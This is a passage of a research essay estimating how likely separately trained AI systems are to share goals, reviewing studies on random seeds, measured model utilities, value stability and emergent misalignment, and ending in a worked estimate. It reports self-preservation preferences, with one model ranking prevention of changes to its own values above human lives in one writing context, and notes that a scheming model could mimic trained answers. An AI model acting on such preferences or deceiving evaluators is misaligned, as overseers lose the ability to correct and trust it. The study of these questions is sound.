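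Of the experiments with repeated runs described here, these come closest to measuring goals, because the agents competently pursue different things in new situations. But an agent that ignores a red line because it relies on the green grid differs from agents trained with other seeds in what it perceives as much as in what it pursues. The agents are also tiny, and the mazes may have been too uniform for them to learn a general concept of shape.

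### When the training data leave the choice to the seed

How much the seed matters depends on the data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on sentences that fit two rules of grammar. In one task, a model turns statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary or the main one gives the same correct question, because "does" is both. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives a correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

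The researchers also trained the models to copy statements and varied the kinds of statement they used. For each mix, they trained models with 50 different seeds. Every model scored 100% on new questions that fitted both rules. On questions where the rules gave different answers, each run that had stabilised scored either 0% or 100%, because it applied one rule throughout.

Models usually learned to move the main verb when most of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", and the first verb when nearly all had their clauses at the end. With mixed data, the outcome could depend on the seed. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the first-verb rule and the rest favoured the main-verb rule, the settled runs split between the two rules. A fairly small change in the data could therefore move the match probability from close to 1 to well below it, even with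 the same architecture and algorithm.

The variety of sentence structures had a similar effect. In data that favoured the main-verb rule, models memorised the structures when the copied statements contained fewer than five, and reliably learned the rule when they contained 50 or more. With between five and 20, training was unstable and the results varied from seed to seed. Some runs swung back and forth between rules until training ended, so the rule the finished model applies depends partly on when the developer stops training.

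The experiment measures grammar rules, not goals, but it is relevant to goals because, as with the yellow line, two different solutions earn full marks in training. If goals behave the same way, a developer who finds little variation between seeds can't assume that the result will hold if the data changes.

### Repeated runs of language models

Pretraining is expensive to repeat, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed set the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled and divided into sequences.

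They gave the finished models multiple-choice questions, such as school science questions, and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means two models always give the same answer, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance. The κ between each model and the first seed of the same size settled at about 0.5. If the questions have four options and the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62.5% of questions.

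Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, when the models had learned much less. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were giving the same wrong answers. Two systems can therefore agree because they share a crude bias, and further training can make them less alike.

Average accuracy does not show most of this variation. It was similar across seeds at each model size, and only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, and in both the training error jumped suddenly during the run. Their unusual accuracy is not evidence that their preferences were unusual.

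PolyPythias measures how often models give the same answers, not whether they have the same goals. Its questions have right answers, so models agree more as they learn, and small models may disagree mainly where they are guessing. We can't infer from a κ of 0.5 on science questions how often two models would value the same things. Van der Wal and colleagues also tested for gender bias and found large differences between runs, but they attribute these more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models. Any study of preferences has the same problem, because a noisy test makes identical tendencies look different.

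Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied something closer to a preference. They tested language models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those found in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate to some purpose, both with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

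In one study, researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three random seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test. Some biases were stable across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Each model's bias scores, averaged over the three seeds, correlated moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

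Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the fine-tuning data, so that each pretrained model learned from the other's data as well as its own. The resulting models had more similar biases if they came from the same pretrained model than if they had the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly the models form groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

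The study concludes that biases come mainly from pretraining. But it did not repeat the pretraining with different seeds, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in text, so it can't separate the effect of a pretraining recipe from the effect of its seed. If the pretraining seed strongly influences a model's tendencies, two developers with the same recipe could still end up with quite different models, and repeating only the fine-tuning would not reveal this. The study also measures patterns in answers, which may reflect how a model handles wording more than what it favours.

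The most recent of these studies measures values directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions whose majority answers differ between two groups of Americans. They post-trained three pretrained models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on mixtures that ranged from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's. They then scored each model by how often its answers matched one group's, leaving out answers that matched neither.

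For the questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, the researchers repeated the post-training with three seeds. The seed changed the order of the data, the starting values of the small set of added weights being trained, and the answers the model sampled during reinforcement learning. The typical standard deviation between seeds was between 0.012 and 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the mix of opinions in the data had a much larger effect, moving one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99.

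The training method also affected the spread. It was smallest, at 0.012 to 0.023, when the last stage of a two-stage process was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. When that stage was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the spread was 0.064 in two of the three models and 0.025 in the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model learns from answers it samples itself. Two runs can sample different answers early on and then receive different rewards. If this also happens in larger systems, developers who rely heavily on reinforcement learning may see more variation between seeds.

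Models with similar scores can still give different answers. Two models that each side with Democrats on 70% of questions and with Republicans on the rest could agree on every question, or on as few as 40% if they side with Republicans on entirely different questions. Estimating the match probability therefore requires comparing the models' answers question by question.

It is also doubtful that these scores reflect values. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers beside them in ascending order, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so the models seem to have learned partly to favour certain option numbers. Three ordinary chat models without this training were also sensitive to order. With the options reversed, about half of the opinions they chose differed from those they chose under other versions of the question.

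The study therefore measures answers to a survey in a particular format. It would be better to ask each model the same question in several ways and check how often its answers agree before comparing it with another run. If a model gives the same answer only 60% of the time when the format changes, disagreement between two runs may have little to do with their seeds.

### Whether larger models vary less

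Some people argue that larger models should vary less from run to run, which would make the systems of the future more alike than today's. The argument starts from a standard way of dividing up a model's average squared error:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average prediction of many runs is from the truth, variance is how widely the individual runs scatter around that average, and noise is error that no model could avoid. In neural networks, variance often rises with size until the network is roughly large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then falls, although statisticians long expected it to keep growing. Past that peak, separate runs of a larger network make more similar predictions.

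The argument is sound for average predictions on data similar to the training data, but differences in goals show up in unfamiliar situations. Qin and colleagues' models all scored 100% on familiar sentences and could still score 0% or 100% on unfamiliar ones, so models can vary little on familiar data and still vary widely on unfamiliar data. A small remaining variance could also be concentrated in the few decisions that reveal a system's goal.

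PolyPythias gives the idea little support within its range of sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues report that agreement settled at about the same moderate level across sizes, and they describe no clear rise from the smallest models to the largest. The timing of changes during training was least consistent at the largest size, even without the two outlying runs. Both outliers were at the largest size, which is weak evidence that larger models vary more. If two outliers fell at random among fifty runs, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time, and both would be at the same size, whichever it was, about 18% of the time.

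Other results from PolyPythias suggest that small models are a useful guide to somewhat larger ones. PolyPythias tracked how the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning changed during training and found very similar paths at all five sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. But the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and similar representations of grammar needn't lead to similar goals. The experiments by Liu and Itzhak used larger models but didn't compare different sizes under the same seeds and recipe. It is still not known whether goals vary less in larger models.

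### Turning repeated runs into an estimate

Suppose that researchers repeat a recipe m times and sort the finished systems into classes of goals that count as the same. If n_g of the systems fall into class g, the natural estimate of the match probability is the share of pairs that agree:

share of agreeing pairs = Σ n_g(n_g − 1) ÷ [m(m − 1)]

For example, if 70 of 100 agents prefer the gem and 30 prefer the line, the share of pairs that agree is (70 × 69 + 30 × 29) ÷ (100 × 99) = 0.576. Adding the squares of the two proportions gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is slightly too high because it also pairs each agent with itself. The error is trivial for 100 runs but large for three. If only two of three runs agree, one of the three pairs matches, so the estimate is 0.33, while adding the squares gives 0.56.

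A hundred runs form 4,950 pairs, but the estimate is only as precise as 100 runs allow. If the runs split 70/30, the true proportion behind the 70% could easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, so the probability that two runs match could be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.67.

The result also depends on how researchers treat systems that fit no class well. Suppose 60 agents prefer the gem, 25 prefer the line and 15 have no preference. If "no preference" counts as its own class, 44% of pairs match. If the researchers leave out those 15 agents, the figure rises to 58%. They should choose the rule before they see the results and base it on what the estimate is for.

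If no obvious classes exist, researchers can give every system the same set of choices and average the agreement over all pairs of systems. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) did this with an older language model, RoBERTa-large. For each of 13 tasks, they fine-tuned the model with five seeds and compared all ten pairs.

On a task that involves choosing which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, average accuracy was 73.2% and two runs gave the same answer 67.6% of the time. Two runs with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time (0.732² + 0.268²), so the runs agreed only a little more often than their accuracy alone would predict. On a task that involves judging whether a film review is positive, two runs agreed 98.1% of the time. These tasks have correct answers and do not measure goals,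 but agreement between runs could be measured the same way for choices between outcomes.

### What a few runs can't reveal

Even if every run gives the same result, a future run might not. If a different result turns up in a fraction r of runs, the chance of not seeing it in m runs is (1 − r)ᵐ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/m, so if none of the m runs gives a different result, a rate of up to about 3/m is still compatible with the evidence at the usual 95% level. The approximation is poor when m is very small, so the table uses the exact calculation.

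| Runs, all with the same result | Outlier rate could be as high as | Match probability could be as low as | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 55% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 89% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 94% | 63% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 99% | 99% |

Itzhak and Liu each used three seeds, which is too few to detect rare outcomes reliably. If one run in 100 produced a model with very different values, three runs would miss it 97% of the time. Three runs can even miss a common outcome. If 70% of runs gave one result and 30% gave another, all three would match 37% of the time.

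A few runs are more useful for ruling out the opposite extreme, in which an enormous range of goals are equally likely. Three matching runs would be strong evidence against that, but they would not rule out a match probability as low as 14%.

How much rare outcomes matter depends on what the estimate is for. If 99% of runs produce the same goal, two systems match at least 98% of the time, so the rare exceptions hardly affect the chance that a given pair would side with each other. But among 100 separately trained systems, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a different goal from the usual one. Rare outcomes therefore matter much more for a claim that all the systems in use will be aligned or misaligned together.

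Finding a single outlier doesn't show how common it is either. One agent in 512 preferred the white gem, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The rate is even less certain because Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed this preference only after searching for unusual ones. To estimate the rate properly, they would have to train a new set of agents and count how many prefer the white gem.

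Researchers rarely have even three runs of a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. Developers almost never repeat a frontier run, because a second one would cost about as much as the first and produce a model with much the same abilities. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments like theirs infeasible on frontier models, and they warn that a finding about one trained model might not hold after retraining with a new seed. Van der Wal and colleagues describe earlier sets of repeated pretraining runs, and the set with the largest models had ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights.

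A developer could still repeat parts of the process by post-training one frontier model with several seeds and running the whole recipe many times at a much smaller scale. The small runs would show how much the pretraining seed matters, which the frontier experiment leaves out. The frontier experiment would show whether post-training behaves differently in a more capable model. Applying the small-scale result to the frontier model would mean assuming that the effect of the pretraining seed doesn't change much with size. Running the small experiment at several sizes would test that assumption over at least part of the range.

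## Measuring how far models built differently agree

Training the same recipe several times with different random seeds shows the effect of the seed. Models from different developers differ in training text, architecture, post-training and seed all at once, so if two of them agree, the comparison can't show which shared cause is responsible. The comparison is still directly relevant to whether rival systems would have the same goals, because different developers will build those systems.

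### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. They used the share of answers favouring an outcome to estimate the probability that the model prefers it.

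The next step was to find utilities that would explain those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each outcome has an average utility μ, and the value a system places on it varies around that average with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x and y have average utilities of 1.5 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the expression in brackets equals 1, and the system should choose x about 84% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities fit the observed ones as well as possible. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of them and concentrated on pairs whose utilities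 looked close.

The fitted utilities predicted a model's other choices more accurately in larger models. Larger models' choices were also more consistent, with fewer cycles in which a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

Each model now had a list of utilities for the same outcomes, and the researchers compared the lists using cosine similarity:

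cosine similarity = Σ u_A(o)u_B(o) ÷ √[Σ u_A(o)² × Σ u_B(o)²]

The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Mazeika and colleagues found that models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects, had more similar utilities. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and found that the utilities within a group varied less as the scores rose. They call this utility convergence.

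They plot these similarities without stating an average, but another of their experiments shows what high and low correlations look like. They had a language model play various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are political allies, had a correlation of 0.98. The simulated Sanders and Donald Trump, who are opponents, had a correlation of 0.13, slightly above the 0 expected for unrelated utilities.

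### Why larger models might look more alike

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data drives the convergence. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't vary the data while holding other things fixed, and at least two other explanations fit the same trend.

One is measurement noise. Random error in two sets of measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is:

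observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A × r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the reliabilities of the two lists, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error. Suppose every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.8. If two small models each have a reliability of 0.4, their observed correlation is 0.32. If two large models each have a reliability of 0.95, it is 0.76. The observed similarity more than doubles although the large models are no more alike than the small ones. Small models did answer less decisively and less consistently, so noise probably explains part of the trend. Researchers could correct for this noise by fitting each model's utilities twice, from separate halves of its answers, and using the agreement between the two fits to estimate reliability.

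Noise can only lower measured agreement, so it can't explain why the largest models have similar utilities. When estimating how likely two models' goals are to match, the level of agreement among the most capable models matters more than how fast agreement rises with capability.

The other explanation is post-training. The models that Mazeika and colleagues list are all chat models, which developers have trained to be helpful and inoffensive. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar convergence in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of studies that used psychological tests on language models. Early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, while modern models consistently score as open, agreeable and emotionally stable. The review attributes the early scores to unfiltered pretraining text and the modern ones to alignment training,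 which systematically favours safe and helpful answers.

If common text explains the similarity, models should stay alike for as long as developers pretrain on much the same material. If post-training explains it, models could move apart as developers write different specifications and get better at making models follow them. Fitting utilities to several developers' models before and after post-training would show when the similarity appears.

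Mazeika and colleagues also showed that post-training can change a model's utilities a good deal. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members drawn from American census data, and recorded which outcomes the members preferred. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 10,000 of these comparisons. On comparisons not used in training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A developer could therefore probably move a model some way towards unusual values, whatever text it had learned from.

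The choice of models matters too. Of the 33 chat models listed in the paper, 14 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and nine are versions of Meta's Llama. In about a quarter of all possible pairs, both models come from the same developer and may share data, methods or even weights. Mazeika and colleagues report that the trend holds across different model families, so this overlap doesn't fully explain it. But an estimate of how often models from different developers agree should exclude pairs from the same developer.

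### Whether the measured utilities are stable

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when the questions were translated, rephrased or placed after pages of unrelated software problems. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a larger change by varying the task the model was doing when it chose. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no stated task. The models were two versions of Llama, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

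The researchers used 50 outcomes in six areas, including human life, money, animals and the model's own survival. They asked each model to compare every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context, then fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done. Each model's overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts.

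Both results can be true because the overall correlation mostly reflects large gaps between areas. Models rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt, whatever they are writing. Their rankings within an area are less stable. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two contexts that differed most averaged 0.71 across the five models and was 0.42 for Qwen.

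The trade-offs between outcomes also changed with context. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs varied far more, but ratios are unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so the median is a better guide than the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings, which don't depend on ratios, changed too. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

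In a separate experiment on opinions about countries, all five models shifted in the same direction when the context changed. Compared with its own average, each model leaned more towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script, and more towards the Global North when it had no stated task. A test that gives every model the same prompt therefore adds a shared influence on their answers, so two systems that do different jobs might agree less than the test suggests.

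To allow for this, researchers could compare different models in the same context, one model in different contexts, and different models in different contexts. If one model agrees with itself across contexts no more than it agrees with another developer's model, it makes little sense to say that the two have different values, or that either has fixed values.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, look for a different kind of instability. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a ladder of seven versions for each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a new medicine, for instance, might run from slight relief of symptoms to a complete cure. They kept 100 ladders after people and another language model had checked them. They then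 had the model choose between every version and 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and counted how often it chose the version.

A coherent model should choose a better version of something over other options at least as often as it chooses a worse version. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard at every step. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the lowest was 10.1%, for a GLM-4.5 model without post-training. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same sequence directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

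This test fails a whole sequence for a single small dip, even though most sequences rose overall. But it passes a completely flat sequence, so a model that rejects every version of an outcome counts as perfectly coherent. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat results, which may have raised its score.

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear sign that coherence grows with size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised the scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but the middle model still scored highest.

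These two studies weaken the case for treating measured utilities as goals. If a system's trade-off between human lives and its own survival depends on whether it is writing an essay or a video script, the measured trade-off isn't a final goal that it carries from one situation to the next. Neither study undermines the finding that large models have similar measured utilities, because both test whether a model's own answers are consistent, and two models could be inconsistent in the same places. The most secure part of the convergence is therefore agreement on the broad order of outcomes. That may be enough for a loose standard, such as whether two systems would both avoid catastrophes, but it is little evidence of whether one would be content with the other in charge.

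### Everyday dilemmas and questionnaires

The outcomes in these experiments are often unlike anything a chatbot deals with. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, instead used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. In one, the writer is choosing between moving to a city and staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability, and the researchers grouped the labels into four broad values. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose an option in every dilemma.

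All three models, from three developers, showed much the same pattern. They chose options based on benevolence and connection least often, and consistently chose options based on exploration and growth over them. The differences between models were small. For example, DeepSeek's model chose achievement significantly more often than security, while the other two showed no significant difference between those values. This is weak evidence of a real gap between developers, because two models with nearly the same preferences can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

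Models with similar totals may still make different choices in individual cases, as with the political scores of post-trained models. Their shared preference for growth may also come from how people describe their dilemmas rather than from the models' values. If a description already favours leaving an unhappy relationship or taking a better job, most sensible advisers might recommend the same thing. Asking a varied group of people to make the same choices would show how much of the agreement is particular to AI systems.

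Models also broadly agree when they answer questionnaires, but on nearly the opposite values from those they favoured in the Reddit dilemmas. Ye and colleagues report that, on tests based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, models favour benevolence, security and conformity and score low on power and achievement. In the dilemmas, benevolence and connection came last and achievement did well. The studies used different models and defined their categories differently, which may explain some of the difference. Ye and colleagues also warn that models tend to give socially desirable answers to questionnaires, and often report different values from those they show in open-ended conversation. Training a model to describe itself as caring can leave its choices in dilemmas unchanged.

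Ye and colleagues also find that value orientations differ between developers' model families, and between versions within a family. Most models avoid harm and favour fairness, but they differ in finer moral preferences. Trhlik and colleagues found similar differences in how models compare countries. On subjective questions, such as which country has the better "vibes", models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic leaned towards the Global South, whereas an earlier audit found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini leaned towards the Global North. As in the utility experiments, models agree less on questions that divide reasonable people than on those where nearly everyone agrees.

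### Whether misaligned models end up alike

These comparisons use models trained to behave well, so they can't show whether systems that failed to learn the intended goals would share the same wrong ones. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces broad misbehaviour, allows a small-scale test of this. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Later studies got similar results by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data.

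If many kinds of bad training data produce the same misaligned character, systems that went wrong for different reasons could still have matching goals. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of model internals that give some evidence for this. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different data developed similar internal directions for misalignment, and Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature that strongly predicted misaligned behaviour. These findings fit the account in which pretraining supplies a set of characters and later training selects one, since different bad examples might all select the same character.

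The training schedule doesn't seem to matter much. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice several times, varying the learning rate differently each time. They looked for a run that had learned the financial data equally well but behaved much better elsewhere, and found none. For that model and data, broad misalignment was the usual result across the schedules they tried.

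Models that share a starting point can all become broadly misaligned yet differ in where and how they misbehave, depending on the data used to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on up to 1,414 ordinary questions, with 50 or 100 answers to each, and found that a model gave harmful answers to some questions and almost none to others. A model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well it would behave on that question afterwards. Fine-tuning the same starting model on different bad data did not produce nearly identical scores question by question, so the starting model did not fully determine the behaviour.

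There is less evidence about models from different families. Zhang and colleagues included Microsoft's Phi-4 when they studied how misalignment grows as a model learns the bad data, but their question-by-question analysis used only Qwen models. Internal directions are also hard to compare across families, because a direction in one network doesn't automatically match one in another network that learned its own representations. Similar directions in fine-tuned copies of one model may come from their shared starting weights.

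It is also unclear how deep emergent misalignment goes. Rao and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. At regular points during training, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model score the answers. When the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misbehaviour, and the model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

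Rao and colleagues tested only one model, but they found that something as superficial as the length of the training answers can change how misaligned a model appears. Two models may therefore get similar misalignment scores because they have picked up a similar style. They also found that the sudden internal changes earlier researchers had linked to emergent misalignment did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. A shared internal signature is therefore weak evidence of a shared goal unless it also predicts what the models do.

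Researchers could test for shared wrong goals more directly by taking pretrained models from different developers, fine-tuning each on different bad data until it misbehaves, and using the utility method to record how its utilities changed. Similar changes would suggest that the models had moved towards the same wrong values. If the models had merely stopped giving the answers that post-training taught them, their utilities might change in different directions. They would still count as misaligned, but the result would not suggest that their goals matched.

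### What agreement should be compared with

Almost any sensible agent would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth. A list with many such outcomes will make very different systems look alike. Suppose that a share c of the variation in each system's utilities comes from judgements that nearly everyone makes, and the rest is the system's own. If the two parts are unrelated to each other, then

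observed correlation = c + (1 − c) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the systems' own parts. With c at 0.8, two systems with nothing else in common would have an observed correlation of 0.8. If their own parts had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 0.9. All the information about what is distinctive in their goals lies in the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, which a report of "high similarity" would hide.

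In the citizens' assembly, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the simulated majority on 73.2% of choices before anyone trained it to, compared with 50% for random answers. This is only a rough baseline, because a larger Llama model played the citizens. A better one would come from people with varied political and moral views. Researchers could subtract these people's average utilities from each model's and compare the remainders, or leave out the outcomes on which nearly all the people agreed.

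A human baseline would not correct for answers that models were trained to give. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models, as measured by their utilities, were strongly opposed to gaining power by force. Developers train chat models to reject coercion, and a schemer would give the same answers, so this reassuring result may not reflect what the models would do. Agreement on such questions may show only that several developers trained their models to answer the same way. It would be more informative to test how models act when they have something to gain from acting differently and see no sign that anyone is watching.

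Besides multiple-choice questions, Mazeika and colleagues asked some open ones, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the model named the option to which it had given the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This shows some consistency between the two ways of asking, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, and a consistent fictional character would pass the same test.

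The researchers also found that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and that this worked better in larger models. The network therefore contains information about those utilities, but a system can represent a value without pursuing it. The model that played the politicians could reproduce both Sanders's and Trump's preferences, so it must have represented something about what each man wants. This doesn't show that it pursues either man's aims when nobody asks it to play him. To show that a represented value is a goal, researchers would need to alter the representation and see whether the model's actions change across many situations.

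Mazeika and colleagues suggest that large models may converge in how they evaluate the world, just as they converge in how they describe it. The idea that their descriptions converge is often called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs and data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. How similar two networks' representations appear depends on the measure, as it does with reward functions. Even if the hypothesis is right about descriptions, it may not extend to goals. A network that describes the world wrongly makes bad predictions, and training corrects it, which pushes networks toward the same description. But a preference for staples over paperclips causes no prediction error, so training will correct it only if it affects the network's reward.

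## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Nobody seems to have published a numerical estimate of how likely separately trained AI systems are to end up with the same goals. Redwood Research says only that this is hard to know, and Carlsmith expects similarly trained models to have similar values but gives no number. The closest figure is 5%, which a forum commenter picked purely for illustration when discussing whether an AI facing shutdown might expect a later system to share its values. A better estimate would have to rely mostly on assumptions.

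### A worked estimate for two rival developers

Suppose two developers with similar methods each train a system, and we want to know whether either system would be content with the other in charge. This question needs a strict standard for matching goals, so in the earlier model of a goal as 20 yes/no features, the systems match only if they agree on all 20.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
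| Features that make up a goal | 20 | Assumed |
| Shared causes settle most features | Yes | Inferred |
| Features they settle | 15 | Assumed |
| Agreement on each of those 15 | 98% | Assumed |
| Agreement on each of the other five | 50% | Assumed |
| Some of the five are linked | Yes | Inferred |
| How strongly they are linked | Three cases | Assumed |
| Agreement between real models from different developers, on one benchmark | 72.2% | Measured, used as a check |

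The inference about shared causes is based on comparisons of existing models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimated how far each of several models leans towards one side in many pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs of models leaned in similar directions, which the paper attributes to overlapping training text and similar alignment objectives. When Itzhak and colleagues changed only the seed, some biases stayed the same and others varied a good deal, which fits the idea that some features are settled and others are not.

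If the features vary separately, the probability of a complete match is

0.98¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 0.739 × 0.031 = 2.3%

Yet the systems agree on 86% of features on average, because (15 × 98% + 5 × 50%) ÷ 20 = 86%. A full match is much less likely because it requires agreement on all 20 features, including the five left to chance. Even if the systems always agreed on the other 15, they would match only 1 time in 32, or 3.1% of the time.

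We can infer very little about complete matches from an average agreement of 86% unless we also know how the disagreements are spread across pairs. The average would be the same in two very different cases. If every pair of systems differed on two or three features, no pair would match completely. If 86% of pairs agreed on everything and the rest disagreed on everything, the probability of a complete match would be 86%.

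Links between features can greatly raise the probability of a match. Suppose the five uncertain features all depend on a single factor, such as whether the system cares about the distant future, so that two systems agree on all five or on none. The match probability is then 0.739 × 0.5 = 37%, sixteen times the earlier figure, though average agreement is still 86%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the same effect in layers of safety measures, where extra layers add no protection if they all fail in the same circumstances. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, and 10% of the time if they always coincide.

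There is some evidence that features of this kind are linked. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared several models' scores on a varied set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, whereas randomly shuffled scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029. The correlation is therefore real but weak. If two 50/50 features have a correlation of r, two independently trained systems agree on both with probability

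(1 + r²) ÷ 4

The chance that two systems match on both features is 25.3% when r is 0.107, barely above the 25% for unrelated features, and 41% when r is 0.8. Weak correlations across all the features would therefore matter little, but a few groups of strongly correlated features could matter a lot, and the tests did show stronger correlations within certain groups.

In a middle case, three of the five features move together and the other two vary separately, which gives 0.739 × 0.5³ = 9.2%. For someone who finds all three cases equally likely, the estimate is their average, (2.3% + 9.2% + 37%) ÷ 3, or about 16%. This is well above the middle case because the one-factor case, at 37%, contributes most of the total. The range from 2.3% to 37% reflects only uncertainty about how the features are linked.

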